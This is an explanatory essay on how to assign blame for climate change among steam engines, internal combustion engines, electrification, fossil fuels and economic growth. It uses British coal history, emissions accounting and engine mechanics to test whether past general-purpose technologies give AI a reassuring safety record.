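# Blame for Climate Change among Steam Power, Combustion Engines and Electrification

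## Why it matters which technology is blamed

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with steam power and electricity, and some find the comparison reassuring. In its simplest form, their argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology (roughly, one that most of the economy comes to use), that earlier ones did not end in catastrophe, and that AI therefore probably will not either.

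The best-known version of the comparison comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they challenge the idea that AI is an existential threat and see it as something like electricity. Some critics reject the comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

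The argument also has a weakness unrelated to AI. Some of the earlier technologies led to climate change, and it is unclear which. Steam engines, petrol engines and coal-fired power stations all release carbon dioxide (CO2). Electric motors release none, though the power stations that supply them may release a lot. People also burned coal in hearths and kilns long before any of these machines existed. Someone who blames the steam engine can still cite electricity as a harmless precedent for AI, while someone who blames coal itself can still cite both steam engines and electricity.

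### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?* They described it as a technology that many sectors use and that keeps improving over a long period. It also has what they called innovational complementarities, meaning that progress in the technology makes invention more rewarding in the industries that use it, and those inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the technology. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor.

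This definition does not include harm. Economists created the category to explain growth, so anyone who uses it to forecast disasters is assuming that technologies with similar economic roles also pose similar dangers. That assumption may be true, but the definition does not support it.

The longest well-known list of general-purpose technologies is in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* (2005), which argues that technological revolutions have driven the West's growth over the last 10,000 years. The list has 24 entries, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Four supply or deliver energy: the water wheel, the steam engine, the internal combustion engine and electricity. Another four are vehicles that depend on engines: the railway, the iron steamship, the motor vehicle and the airplane. Several, such as writing, the factory system and mass production, are not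 machines. The list leaves out coal, oil and gas because they are resources, and economic growth because that is what the list is meant to explain.

The count of 24 is not very firm. In a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define the category by a technology's technical character, not its measured effect on the whole economy, and accept that marginal cases may stay uncertain. For example, early railways were steam engines on wheels, so a list with separate entries for the steam engine and the railway counts steam twice. A critic who blames steam for climate change could reasonably mark down one entry or both.

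### Reference classes, base rates and who gets the charge

Someone who argues from past technologies is forecasting from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case. The base rate is the share of those past cases in which the outcome of interest occurred.

Suppose a householder wants to know how likely a plumber is to flood the kitchen. The plumber's last twenty jobs are a natural reference class. If one of them ended in a flood, the base rate is 5%. Another class, such as every plumber in town or only this plumber's kitchen jobs, would probably have given a different number, a difficulty forecasters know well.

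Climate change raises a different problem. Suppose that in the one job out of twenty that went wrong, the plumber ran a pipe behind a wall and a tiler then drilled into it. A householder who blames the tiler gets a base rate of zero for the plumber, while one who blames the plumber gets 5%. They agree about which jobs to count and that the kitchen flooded, and disagree only about whom to blame for the flood.

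The history of technology has the same gap in it. Call the list of past technologies, together with the catastrophes that people charge to each, the safety record. To fill it in for climate change, someone needs an attribution rule, a stated procedure for deciding which cause to charge with an emission, and for how much of it. If the rule puts all the warming down to fossil fuels as a resource, climate change adds no catastrophe to the list of 24. If it marks down steam, internal combustion and electricity alike, it adds three. (Whether the warming so far amounts to a catastrophe of the kind people fear from AI is a further dispute, and no attribution rule will settle it.)

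Governments have argued for decades about how to divide responsibility for emissions among countries, rather than among technologies. China emits more CO2 per year than any other country, but the United States has emitted the most since the Industrial Revolution. *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) makes this point in response to people who blame only China. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan et al., 2026) reports each country's fossil emissions under two accounting rules. If a Chinese factory makes washing machines for Germany, territorial accounting assigns the CO2 to China, while consumption-based accounting assigns it to Germany. Both rules are reasonable, and the choice between them doesn't change the amount of CO2 in the air.

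### How much carbon dioxide there is to assign

Warming is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions, meaning all the CO2 that people have released since some starting date. Plants, soils and oceans absorb about half of what people emit fairly quickly. Katz-Rosene gives the split for the past decade as 22% to the land, 27% to the oceans and 48% left in the atmosphere, with an unexplained mismatch of 3%. Much of what stays in the atmosphere will still be there in centuries, so a tonne from a Victorian mill counts for about as much as a tonne from a power station today. Blame for the warming therefore has to cover the whole history of emissions. Methane and other gases add to the warming, but CO2 accounts for most of it.

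The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, draws up the world's CO2 accounts each year. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for 2026 and another 5.1 billion from changes in land use, such as deforestation and peat fires. The total is 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that the fossil figure covers cement as well as fuel, and that cement works release CO2 from heated limestone as well as from whatever they burn.

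Those 38.2 billion tonnes are 0.4% less than the year before, though the estimate ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Carbon Brief attributes most of the dip to lower oil use after the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz. Because warming follows the cumulative total, which still grows by almost as much as the year before, a dip of this size does very little for the climate. Far larger drops have barely changed the long-term trend. CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, shows that fossil emissions were about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 and fell by 5.7% in the pandemic year of 2020, then began rising again.

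Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that emissions from 1850 to the end of 2025 totalled 755 billion tonnes of carbon, with an uncertainty of 65 billion either way. Multiplying by 3.664 to include the weight of the oxygen gives about 2,770 billion tonnes of CO2. Emissions in 2026 bring the total to roughly 2,800 billion. Human-caused warming reached 1.36 °C in 2024. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* projects that the concentration of CO2 in the air will average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, up 54% from about 278 in 1750. Each further 180 billion tonnes of CO2 will cause another 0.1 °C of warming, and at the present rate it takes a little over four years to emit that much.

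Land use accounts for about a third of cumulative CO2 emissions, some 250 of the 755 billion tonnes of carbon. Clearing forests was at first the main way people added CO2 to the air, and fossil fuels became the dominant source only around 1950. Forests can be cleared with axes and fire, without any engine. The land-use figure has an uncertainty of about a quarter. Hausfather and Friedlingstein (2025), in *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025*, report that the project revised its historical estimates upward that year, partly because it had stopped using one of its four models. Even a much lower figure would leave a large amount of emissions that cannot easily be blamed on steam or electricity.

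Most fossil emissions are also recent. About 84% of the fossil carbon that people released between 1850 and 2024 dates from 1960 or later, based on totals from Friedlingstein and colleagues. Piston steam engines had largely fallen out of use by then, so anyone who blames steam for most of the warming must mean more than the engines of the Industrial Revolution.

### One tonne from a coal-fired power station

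Coal produced about 42% of fossil CO2 in 2025 by Hausfather and Friedlingstein's figures, more than any other source. Most of the world's coal goes to power stations, so a tonne of CO2 from one of them is a fair test case.

A tonne of CO2 contains about 273 kilograms of carbon, the amount in roughly 400 kilograms of good hard coal. Mills grind the coal to powder and fans blow it into a furnace, where the carbon burns and becomes CO2. The whole tonne has then formed and is leaving through the chimney, and the rest of the station uses the heat. Water boils in tubes around the furnace, and the high-pressure steam drives a turbine. The turbine spins a magnet inside the generator's wire coils, which produces a current that transformers and power lines carry to consumers. A little over a third of the coal's heat becomes electricity. This yields around one megawatt-hour per tonne of CO2, about what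 a typical British home uses in four or five months.

The tonne could most obviously be attributed to coal, which supplied all the carbon. But coal left in the ground causes no warming, and this coal was mined because a boiler and a turbine could turn its heat into motion. Both are steam technology, developed directly from eighteenth-century engines, so the tonne could also be attributed to steam. However, nuclear power stations also drive turbines with steam, and their reactors burn no carbon.

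The generator and the grid seem less to blame because they emit almost nothing themselves and work equally well with falling water or wind. But without them, the station would have had almost nothing to sell. The grid lets millions of people use the heat of coal without handling it, which is a large part of why so much coal is burned. The demand comes from customers such as aluminium smelters and families boiling kettles, and it rises as the economy grows. If there had been fewer people, or poorer ones, the utility might never have built the station.

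Removing any one of the five causes (the coal, the steam plant, the electrical system, the customer or the economy) would probably have prevented this particular tonne, so asking which was necessary doesn't settle the blame. Charging the full tonne to each would count five tonnes when only one was emitted. Some rule has to divide the tonne or assign it all to one cause, and the choice of rule is itself open to dispute.

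A tonne of carbon dioxide from a petrol car involves oil, an engine and a driver, but no turbine or grid. Conclusions about blame for a power station's emissions therefore cannot simply be applied to the car's, which is one reason a single technology is unlikely to be to blame for all of climate change.

### Five candidates

Steam engines, internal combustion engines and electrification are three of the five serious candidates for blame for climate change. Steam engines came first and turned heat from coal into motion. Internal combustion engines, including petrol, diesel and jet engines, burn most of the world's oil. Electrification, the spread of electric power through homes and industry, gave coal its largest market. All three are on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies, so blaming any of them counts against the safety record of such technologies.

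The remaining candidates are fossil fuels as a resource and industrial growth, the long rise in output and income that increased demand for energy of every kind. Neither is a general-purpose technology, so if they are to blame, climate change does little to weaken the reassuring argument about AI. That conclusion is convenient for the argument, and a sceptic will ask whether, without engines, people would have mined so much coal or incomes could have risen so far.

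Blame here means causal responsibility, not moral guilt. A storm can be to blame for a power cut in this sense. Guilt requires a person or an institution that knew, or ought to have known, what would follow. James Watt, who improved the steam engine in the 1760s and 1770s, had no way of knowing that the gas from burning coal could change the climate, which is a good defence of him but doesn't change how much CO2 the engines released. The guilt of oil companies and governments is debated, and depends on what they knew and when. A forecaster can leave that debate aside, because the forecaster wants to know what earlier technologies caused, whatever anyone intended. Causal blame also doesn't imply that the world would have been better off without the technology, since a machine can warm the planet and still have been worth building.

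## Steam engines in British mines, mills and railways

The case against the steam engine is mostly about Britain. Malm (2013), in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, reports that as late as 1850 Britain released more than 60% of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels. But the British had burned coal in hearths and smithies for centuries before the first steam engine. How much blame steam deserves therefore depends on how much of the coal went into engines, and on whether Britain would have burned nearly as much without them.

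### From pumping water to turning wheels

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. A boiler filled an upright cylinder with steam, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum under the piston. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, so as it fell, the other end rose and pulled up rods that lifted the water. The weight of the rods then tipped the beam back, fresh steam entered the cylinder, and the cycle began again.

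The engine used a great deal of coal because each jet of water cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam then had to reheat. Bottomley (2024) writes in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that the engine paid only at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, and at the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where the ore was valuable enough to cover the cost.

James Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. This cut the coal needed for a given amount of pumping by more than half. But the piston still only moved up and down, and the machines in a cotton mill needed a turning shaft. Watt added gears to convert the beam's rocking into rotation, and let steam into each end of the cylinder in turn so that both strokes delivered power. Malm dates the breakthrough to a patent of 1784. From then on, an engine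 could turn the same shaft as a waterwheel and drive almost any machine in a factory.

Some owners had already got round the problem by using a pumping engine to lift water back above a waterwheel, which then turned the machinery. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”*, count at least 213 such engines in Britain by 1800.

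Railways needed much smaller and lighter engines than Newcomen's and Watt's, which used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. In the early 1800s, Richard Trevithick and other engineers built engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly, with no condenser. These were small enough to put on wheels, and by the 1830s locomotives were hauling coal and passengers between British towns.

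### Steam's share of British coal

Homes burned between half and two thirds of Britain's coal in 1800, according to estimates Malm collects, and the iron industry used 10–15%. The usual figure for steam engines is about a tenth, but its origin is unclear. The Soft Machines blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* takes it from the energy historian Vaclav Smil, who was quoting someone else's estimate.

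The figure is at least plausible. Bottomley cites the historian John Kanefsky's estimate that England's engines had a combined 35,000–40,000 horsepower in 1800. If 40,000 horsepower of engines ran for 4,000 hours a year and burned 15–20 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, a reasonable rate for a mixture of Newcomen and Watt engines, they would have used 1.1–1.4 million tons a year. That is 7–10% of the about 15 million tons Britain mined in 1800.

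Homes' share of British coal use fell below half in the 1820s. By 1855 it was 25%, while general manufacturing used 31%. The historian Roy Church, who divided British coal use by type of user for 1830 to 1913, thought that steam-powered factories and workshops contributed most to its growth. Fouquet (2020), in *UK Historical Energy Dataset*, relies on Church's breakdown for the nineteenth century, but had to separate coal from coke by assuming that each sector used them in the same proportions as in 1900.

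Even with that correction, a breakdown of coal use by user can't show what share went to steam engines. A brewery might burn coal under an engine's boiler and under the copper in which it boiled the beer, and the breakdown would count both as brewing.

The same difficulty affects the official figures for 1917, which a minister gave to Parliament, as recorded in Hansard. They cover 183 million tons. The last column below is a judgement about each kind of user and was not part of the minister's answer.

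| Use of coal in 1917 | Million tons | Share | Part that drove steam engines or turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway locomotives | 13 | 7% | Nearly all |
| Electricity works | 7 | 4% | Nearly all |
| Textiles | 9 | 5% | Most |
| Quarries and mines other than coal mines | 2½ | 1% | Most |
| Metal industries, except blast furnaces | 30 | 16% | Some |
| Food, chemicals, paper, building materials and other industries | 19½ | 11% | Some |
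| Blast furnaces | 19½ | 11% | Little |
| Gas works | 18½ | 10% | Little |
| Domestic, mercantile and other, including the Admiralty and coastal ships | 64 | 35% | Little, apart from ships |

Steam power accounted for at least 20 million tons of coal, or 11% of the total, counting only locomotives and power stations. The power stations burned their coal to drive steam turbines, but one could equally attribute it to electricity. Adding textile mills and quarries brings the figure to 31½ million tons, or 17%, although mills also used some coal to heat dye vats and buildings.

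If every industry except gas works and blast furnaces burned coal only to drive engines, steam's share would be 44%, or 81 million tons. This upper limit is certainly too high, because forges and brick kilns also needed coal for heat. If half the coal in the two rows marked "some" went to engines, steam's share would be about 31%, but the official figures provide no basis for choosing half rather than a quarter or three quarters.

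Counting all the coal burned by ships would raise all these percentages. The 64 million tons in the last row include 1¼ million for coastal steamers and an unstated amount for the Admiralty, and 1917 was a war year. The official total also excludes all the coal that left the country and the coal that collieries burned themselves, much of it to power pumps and winding gear. According to the World Socialist Movement's *The Decline of Coal*, Britain mined 287 million tons in 1913, of which nearly 100 million went abroad or into the bunkers of ships bound for foreign ports. The ships burned their share to make steam, while foreign buyers used British coal for everything from locomotives to stoves.

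Steam engines probably burned about a tenth of British coal in 1800 and between a ninth and just under half in 1917, not counting ships. Hearths, furnaces and gas works burned much of the rest, which makes it hard to blame engines alone.

### Why cotton masters gave up cheaper water

Percentages like these may understate steam's importance if, as Malm argues, the engine changed what coal was for. In his account, household demand for coal could grow only about as fast as the population. Once coal could power machinery, it could be used to produce almost any commodity, and demand for it could grow as fast as industry did. Malm calls the result a fossil economy, one whose growth depends on burning more and more fossil fuel.

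On this account, the turning point was the British cotton industry's slow move from water to steam. In 1786 the Robinson brothers installed the first rotary steam engine to drive a cotton mill, at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire, but they found the coal too expensive and went back to water power. In 1800 British cotton mills had 84 Boulton & Watt engines and about a thousand waterwheels. Steam overtook water in the industry only between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s.

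Water power was still cheaper than steam when that happened. Malm cites an estimate by the historian Stanley Chapman that in 1840 one horsepower cost a cotton mill £86 from steam and £59 from water. Water power did not seem to be scarce either. In a 1983 study, Robert Gordon reconstructed the flow of eleven rivers in the textile districts. He found that mills in 1838 used 3.4% of the potential power of the Irwell, which runs through Manchester, and no more than 7.2% of that of any river he studied.

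The engineer Robert Thom built a system of reservoirs and channels at Greenock, near Glasgow, that supplied water power to new mill sites. Seven years after it opened, about thirty of the sites were still unlet, while mill owners were building steam factories in Glasgow, where power cost nearly seven times as much. Thom said mill owners chose Glasgow because it had a trained population ready for factory work.

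Malm builds on that explanation. The best streams were often in remote valleys, where an owner had to build a whole village and persuade people to move there. If he dismissed workers for striking, he had to recruit from a distance again. This problem grew after 1824, when Parliament repealed the laws against trade unions and a wave of strikes followed. Replacing workers was easier in Manchester, where McConnel & Kennedy, one of the city's largest spinning firms, boasted that it hired new workers if its own had not turned up by eight or nine on a Monday morning.

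Steam also gave owners more control over working hours. Rivers flooded in winter and shrank in summer. The Quarry Bank mill in Cheshire could do only three quarters of its usual work for some weeks of a dry season. Owners of water mills had sent workers home when the river failed and made them work longer days when it recovered. The Factory Act of 1833, which limited the hours of children and young people in textile mills, allowed water mills only half an hour a day to make up lost time. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 was stricter still. Steam mills could adapt to shorter hours by running the engine faster. The manager of one cotton mill told a factory inspector that its weavers now produced as much cloth in ten hours as they had in twelve, and two spinners at another mill said they produced nearly as much as before.

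Larger reservoirs might have evened out the rivers' flow. *Fleeing the Flowing Commons* (Malm, 2014) describes several schemes from the 1820s and 1830s, the largest of which never went ahead. *Book Review* (Tomaney, 2017), on Malm's later book about the subject, attributes this partly to the need for competing mill owners to cooperate on a shared reservoir, whereas each could run a steam engine alone.

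#### Replies to Malm

*Intermittency, Location and Energy Transitions*, a critique from the University of Toronto Mississauga, argues instead that owners chose steam because it was the better investment. Steam engines cost more to run than water wheels, but a steam mill in a town earned more. It paid less for transport, had skilled workers and specialist services nearby, and did not have to stop when the river ran low.

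Much of this is compatible with Malm's evidence. Being able to replace a striking spinner by Monday morning gave owners power over labour and also helped profits. The two sides disagree about how much of steam's advantage came from discipline and how much from things like cheaper transport, and neither has measured the split. This may not matter much for blaming steam, because in both accounts owners paid extra for an engine that could run anywhere and at any hour. Steam engines could do this because coal, unlike a river, can be carted and stored. If the deeper cause was the pursuit of profit, some of the blame belongs to capitalism or growth rather than to the machine.

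The claim that water was plentiful has held up less well in the place where it matters most. Jonell and colleagues mapped the potential water power of all of Britain at a resolution of 50 metres. They used a census of more than 26,000 mill sites taken from old maps, along with climate records from the 1890s as a stand-in for the drier early nineteenth century. They then compared the results with the power that textile mills reported in 1838.

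For most of the country, Jonell and colleagues agree with Gordon. No county used more than 14% of its water power, and most used less than 2%. But in the Mersey Basin, which contains Greater Manchester, textile mills used 26% on average. On the Irwell the figure was 40%, more than ten times Gordon's, and on some tributaries the mills would have needed more than the whole usable flow if they had all run at once. The estimates differ partly because Gordon had much coarser maps and weather data, and because Jonell and colleagues left out moorland and anything above 300 metres, where hardly anyone had ever built a mill.

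They conclude that there was no national energy crisis, but that a local shortage pushed Manchester's owners towards steam. Cotton was the first big industry to adopt steam, and Manchester was its centre, so the shortage explains much of Malm's puzzle, but not all of it. Glasgow's owners chose steam even though Thom's sites nearby were empty, and Manchester's shortage arose partly because so many owners wanted mills there.

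The historian Tony Wrigley argues instead that the supply of land was the limit. Before coal, nearly all heat came from wood, and most motion came from people and animals fed from the land. Wrigley calculated how much woodland England and Wales would have needed to replace their coal. The total was 4.3 million acres in 1750 (13% of their land area), 11.2 million in 1800 (35%) and 48.1 million in 1850 (one and a half times their land area). An economy that relied on wood could not have grown as large as Britain's was by 1850.

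Malm replies that this doesn't explain the use of steam engines, because waterwheels need no woodland and nobody was proposing to run cotton mills on firewood or horses. That seems right about the cotton industry in the 1830s. But Wrigley's calculation covers all coal, most of which supplied heat, and water power couldn't have replaced it for smelting iron or heating London. The calculation is therefore better evidence for the importance of coal than of steam engines.

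### Could Britain have done without steam?

Economic historians have tried to measure how much steam mattered by estimating its social saving, the extra cost of producing the same output by the next-best method. If a mill pays £100 a year for steam power and would have to pay £130 for water power, the social saving is £30. The total saving from all engines, divided by national income, is the share of income the country would have lost without steam.

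The estimated savings from steam are small. Bottomley reports that Nick von Tunzelmann put the cost of replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 at 0.2% of national income. Von Tunzelmann relied on a count of 1,330 engines built during the eighteenth century. A later count found about 2,500, but doubling his estimate would still leave it below 0.5%. Nicholas Crafts calculated savings of 0.02% of GDP for 1800–30, 0.3% for 1830–50 and 1.2% for 1850–70. For comparison, Robert Fogel estimated that American railways saved about 5% of GDP in 1890, and concluded that even they were not indispensable.

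These numbers measure income, so they don't reduce steam's blame for its own carbon emissions. If waterwheels and windmills could have replaced the engines of 1800 at a cost of 0.2% of national income, avoiding the coal they burned would have been cheap. But a low social saving weakens the broader claim that steam made possible the economic growth that led people to burn coal everywhere else.

Bottomley thinks the estimates are far too low, for two reasons. One is that historians have undercounted engines. Most of their figures come from the Factory Returns, which government inspectors compiled to enforce the laws on child and female labour. Until 1860 the returns covered only textile mills, and even the much broader return of 1870 excluded flour mills, farms and waterworks.

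To find out how much was missing, Bottomley compiled a census of stationary engines in Suffolk from 1800 to 1870. The sources included the production registers of two local engine makers, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. Suffolk was a farming county with no mines and had been slow to adopt steam. It was also one of only eight English counties with a complete return for 1870, and its inspector seems to have been unusually diligent. If the return missed many engines even there, it probably missed many elsewhere.

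The census found 305 engines with 5,186 horsepower in use in 1870, against 1,792 horsepower in the Factory Return. Some of the gap came from flour mills and other users outside the inspectors' remit, but even in the industries the return was supposed to cover, the true figure was about twice the official one. The census count is probably still too low, because Bottomley assumed a modest eight horsepower where there was no evidence of an engine's power, and because the census leaves out portable engines, which farmers used widely.

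Bottomley then applied Suffolk's rate of omission to manufacturing across the United Kingdom. With further adjustments for other sectors, this gives a national capacity of 3,297,150 horsepower in 1870, 60% above Kanefsky's earlier estimate of 2,065,000. The total is less secure than the Suffolk census. Bottomley argues that the return must have been worse in counties that didn't complete it. But a giant cotton mill in Lancashire would have been harder for an inspector to overlook than a small brewery in Suffolk, so Lancashire's rate of omission may have been lower.

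A higher figure for engine power does not raise estimates of Britain's past emissions, which are based on how much coal the country mined and burned. It only means that engines burned some of the coal that historians might otherwise have attributed to kilns, vats and hearths. The revised figures imply about 770,000 more horsepower in use than Kanefsky thought. At 3,000 hours a year and five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, those engines would have burned about five million tons a year, or roughly 5% of the coal that Britain used at home in 1870.

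Bottomley also disputes the assumption that water or wind could always have replaced steam at some cost. London's main sewers relied on four pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower. A good waterwheel produced about 40 horsepower, so replacing the stations' steam engines would have taken more than sixty wheels along small tributaries that probably had no suitable site for even one. Eight private companies used another 10,566 horsepower to supply the city with fresh water.

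Towns outside the big cities also ran into the limits of water and wind power. In 1858 the market town of Bury St Edmunds asked for advice on raising water from its river and was told that water power could not possibly do it. The next year the town installed a steam engine of only about eight horsepower. In 1841 Ipswich had 17 windmills with a combined capacity of 116 horsepower. Five years later a single steam-powered flour mill there had about 128 horsepower and could grind on windless days.

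These cases are convincing for pumping and for factories packed together in towns, but Bottomley gives no new figure for the social saving. They also provide little evidence about the classic period of the Industrial Revolution, roughly 1760 to 1830. As late as 1837 Suffolk had only 16 recorded engines, and Bottomley accepts that finding more engines in 1850 and 1870 does not show that steam started industrialisation. That finding does suggest that, without steam, Britain would have been poorer and less urban by the second half of the century, and so would have burned less coal in its homes and furnaces too.

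### Coal that steam helped others to burn

Steam may also share the blame for coal burned outside engines, because engines helped to mine it. Cartwright says in *Coal Mining in the British Industrial Revolution* that the steam engine was invented to drain flooded mines so that miners could reach more coal. Tunnels, or pumps driven by horses or waterwheels, could drain shallow pits, but deeper ones filled with water faster than such pumps could remove it. If a London household burned coal from a seam that only a Newcomen engine could keep dry, part of the smoke from its chimney is arguably due to steam.

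How large a part steam engines played depends on how much deep coal Britain needed. Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, argue that the mines could have expanded before 1760 without any new technique. Their evidence is the rent that mine operators paid landowners in north-east England. If everyone had expected coal to become much harder to reach, the owners of easily mined seams could have charged high rents or saved the coal for later. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents in the 1740s come to about 42% of the price of coal at the pit. Actual rents averaged about 10%, so landowners evidently didn't expect deeper coal to cost much more to mine.

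That is good evidence against the historian Michael Flinn's view that coal stayed affordable only because of constant technical progress. It is weaker evidence against the importance of the steam pump, because the calculation starts from the technology of the 1740s, when collieries had already been using Newcomen engines for about thirty years. Perhaps landowners were relaxed about deep seams because they knew that engines could drain them. The post on Soft Machines treats the Newcomen engine as a result of growing demand for coal, but the engine could still be what allowed collieries to meet that demand.

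Steam also moved coal, as railways and steamships made it cheaper far from the mines. Coastal shipping still remained important for a long time, and in the early 1860s barely 30% of London's coal arrived by rail.

The other indirect route is efficiency. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that engines which used less coal would lead Britain to burn more of it, because efficiency makes power cheaper and people then use more power. Economists now call this extra use the rebound effect.

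A more efficient steam engine raises total coal use only if the use of power grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. Suppose a mill replaces an engine that burns ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour with one that burns five. If the mill uses the same amount of power as before, its coal use falls by half. If cheaper power leads it to use twice as much, its coal use stays the same. If it uses three times as much, it burns 50% more coal than before.

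Jevons's best-known example was ironmaking. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold. Any improvement in coal efficiency, in a furnace or an engine, can increase total coal use in this way.

The history of steam power fits Jevons's argument but does not quite prove it. Newcomen's engine used so much coal that it hardly spread beyond mines, and it could never have run a brewery in Suffolk. Between 1800 and 1870 British steam power grew roughly fiftyfold, while the coal needed for each horsepower-hour fell by perhaps two thirds or three quarters, so engines burned more than ten times as much coal by the end of the period. But population, incomes and exports were also growing, and some of that increase would have happened even if engines had not improved. In Suffolk, where steam power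 doubled every six or seven years from the late 1830s, Bottomley finds that the growth began before efficient high-pressure engines were common in industry. It coincided with better coastal shipping and a new dock at Ipswich, which made coal cheaper.

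## Petrol cars, diesel engines and jets

An internal combustion engine burns its fuel in the same air that then pushes the piston, so it doesn't need a steam engine's furnace and boiler. This makes it much lighter than a steam engine of the same power, and light enough for a car or an aircraft. Internal combustion engines now produce about a quarter of the world's fossil CO2, nearly all of it from oil. Some of the blame might still belong elsewhere, because Americans could buy electric cars before petrol cars became dominant, and the same engines can run on alcohol.

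### How the engines work

The German engineer Nikolaus Otto built the first successful four-stroke engine in 1876, and most petrol cars still use a version of its cycle. The piston first moves down and draws in a mixture of air and petrol vapour. It then rises and squeezes the mixture into about a tenth of the space. A spark ignites it, and the hot gas drives the piston down in the only stroke that delivers power. Finally, the piston rises again and pushes out the burnt gas, while a flywheel keeps the shaft turning.

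Compressing the mixture of petrol and air more gets more work out of each litre of fuel. In an idealised Otto engine, the share of the heat that becomes motion is 1 − 1/r^0.4, where r is the compression ratio, the largest volume of the gas divided by the smallest. A ratio of 4 gives 43% and a ratio of 10 gives 60%. Real engines convert about 25–40%, because heat escapes through the cylinder walls and moving parts rub. Designers can't raise the ratio indefinitely, since petrol vapour explodes by itself when compressed too much.

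Rudolf Diesel avoided that limit in the 1890s by compressing air alone, to a fifteenth of its volume or less. This heats the air to more than 500 °C, so the fuel ignites without a spark as soon as the engine sprays it in. Diesel engines waste less fuel than petrol engines, and the largest ones, in ships, turn about half of the fuel's heat into motion.

Engineers also count the jet engine as an internal combustion engine, though it has no pistons. A compressor forces air into a chamber where kerosene burns continuously. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor and usually a large fan. The air leaving the back of the engine pushes the aircraft forward.

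All these machines benefit from liquid fuel, which flows through a pipe and needs no stoker. It also holds a lot of energy for its weight. A litre of petrol contains about 9 kilowatt-hours, and even in a 1900 car that wasted 85% of that energy, it did as much work as about 70 kilograms of the lead batteries of the time.

### Counting the emissions

A litre of petrol weighs about 740 grams, of which 86%, or 636 grams, is carbon. Multiplying this by 3.664 to account for the added oxygen gives 2.3 kilograms of CO2, about three times the weight of the petrol. A car that uses seven litres per 100 kilometres therefore emits a tonne of CO2 roughly every 6,000 kilometres.

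The German development agency GIZ reports in *Tracking Global Progress on Cleaner Transport* (2026) that transport produced 16% of all greenhouse gas emissions in 2024. Aviation and shipping each accounted for 11% of transport's emissions, rail for 1% and road vehicles for nearly all the rest. Total greenhouse gas emissions that year were 53.2 billion tonnes, according to *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database, EDGAR. This total counts other gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Transport emits little besides CO2, so the table compares the resulting transport figures with fossil CO2 emissions of about 38 billion tonnes.

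| Machines | CO2 in 2024, billion tonnes | Share of fossil CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light road vehicles | 3.9 | 10% |
| Lorries and buses | 2.6 | 7% |
| Ships | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| Aircraft | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| Trains | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Off-road machinery (rough estimate) | 0.8–1.1 | 2–3% |
| Total | about 9½ | about 25% |

The road total is a little higher than the 15% of all CO2 that Our World in Data (2025) gives for 2018, using International Energy Agency (IEA) figures. Aviation's share is about 2.5% in both sources. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projected that emissions from international aviation would rise by 6.8% that year. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from international aviation and international shipping to fall by 1% each in 2026.

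Off-road machinery, such as tractors, diggers and diesel generators, is the hardest part to estimate. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives world demand for petrol, diesel, kerosene and fuel oil in 2024 as 66.6 million barrels a day. Burning all of it would release about 9.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly 1.4 billion more than transport emits. This difference is an upper limit for off-road machinery, because it also includes oil burned in boilers, stoves and lamps. The figure of 2–3% of fossil CO2 is a guess that falls below that limit.

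Most people probably think of an internal combustion engine as the kind under a car's bonnet. That definition excludes jets, which lowers the total to 22% or 23%. Counting only road vehicles lowers it to 17%, and counting only cars and other light vehicles lowers it to 10%. The total under the engineering definition could also be higher, because that definition includes the gas turbines that generate electricity, which would add several percentage points.

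The engines' share of emissions since 1850 is less certain. Oil has produced roughly a third of all fossil CO2 to date. Engines account for about three quarters of oil emissions now, but their share was lower when many more homes and power stations burned oil. If that share averaged 60%, internal combustion has produced about a fifth of all fossil CO2, or some 370 billion tonnes. That is about 13% of all the CO2 people have released since 1850, including emissions from land use.

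### Steam, electric and petrol cars in 1900

American carmakers built fewer petrol cars than steam or electric ones in 1900. Historians usually quote a total of 4,192 cars for that year, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol.

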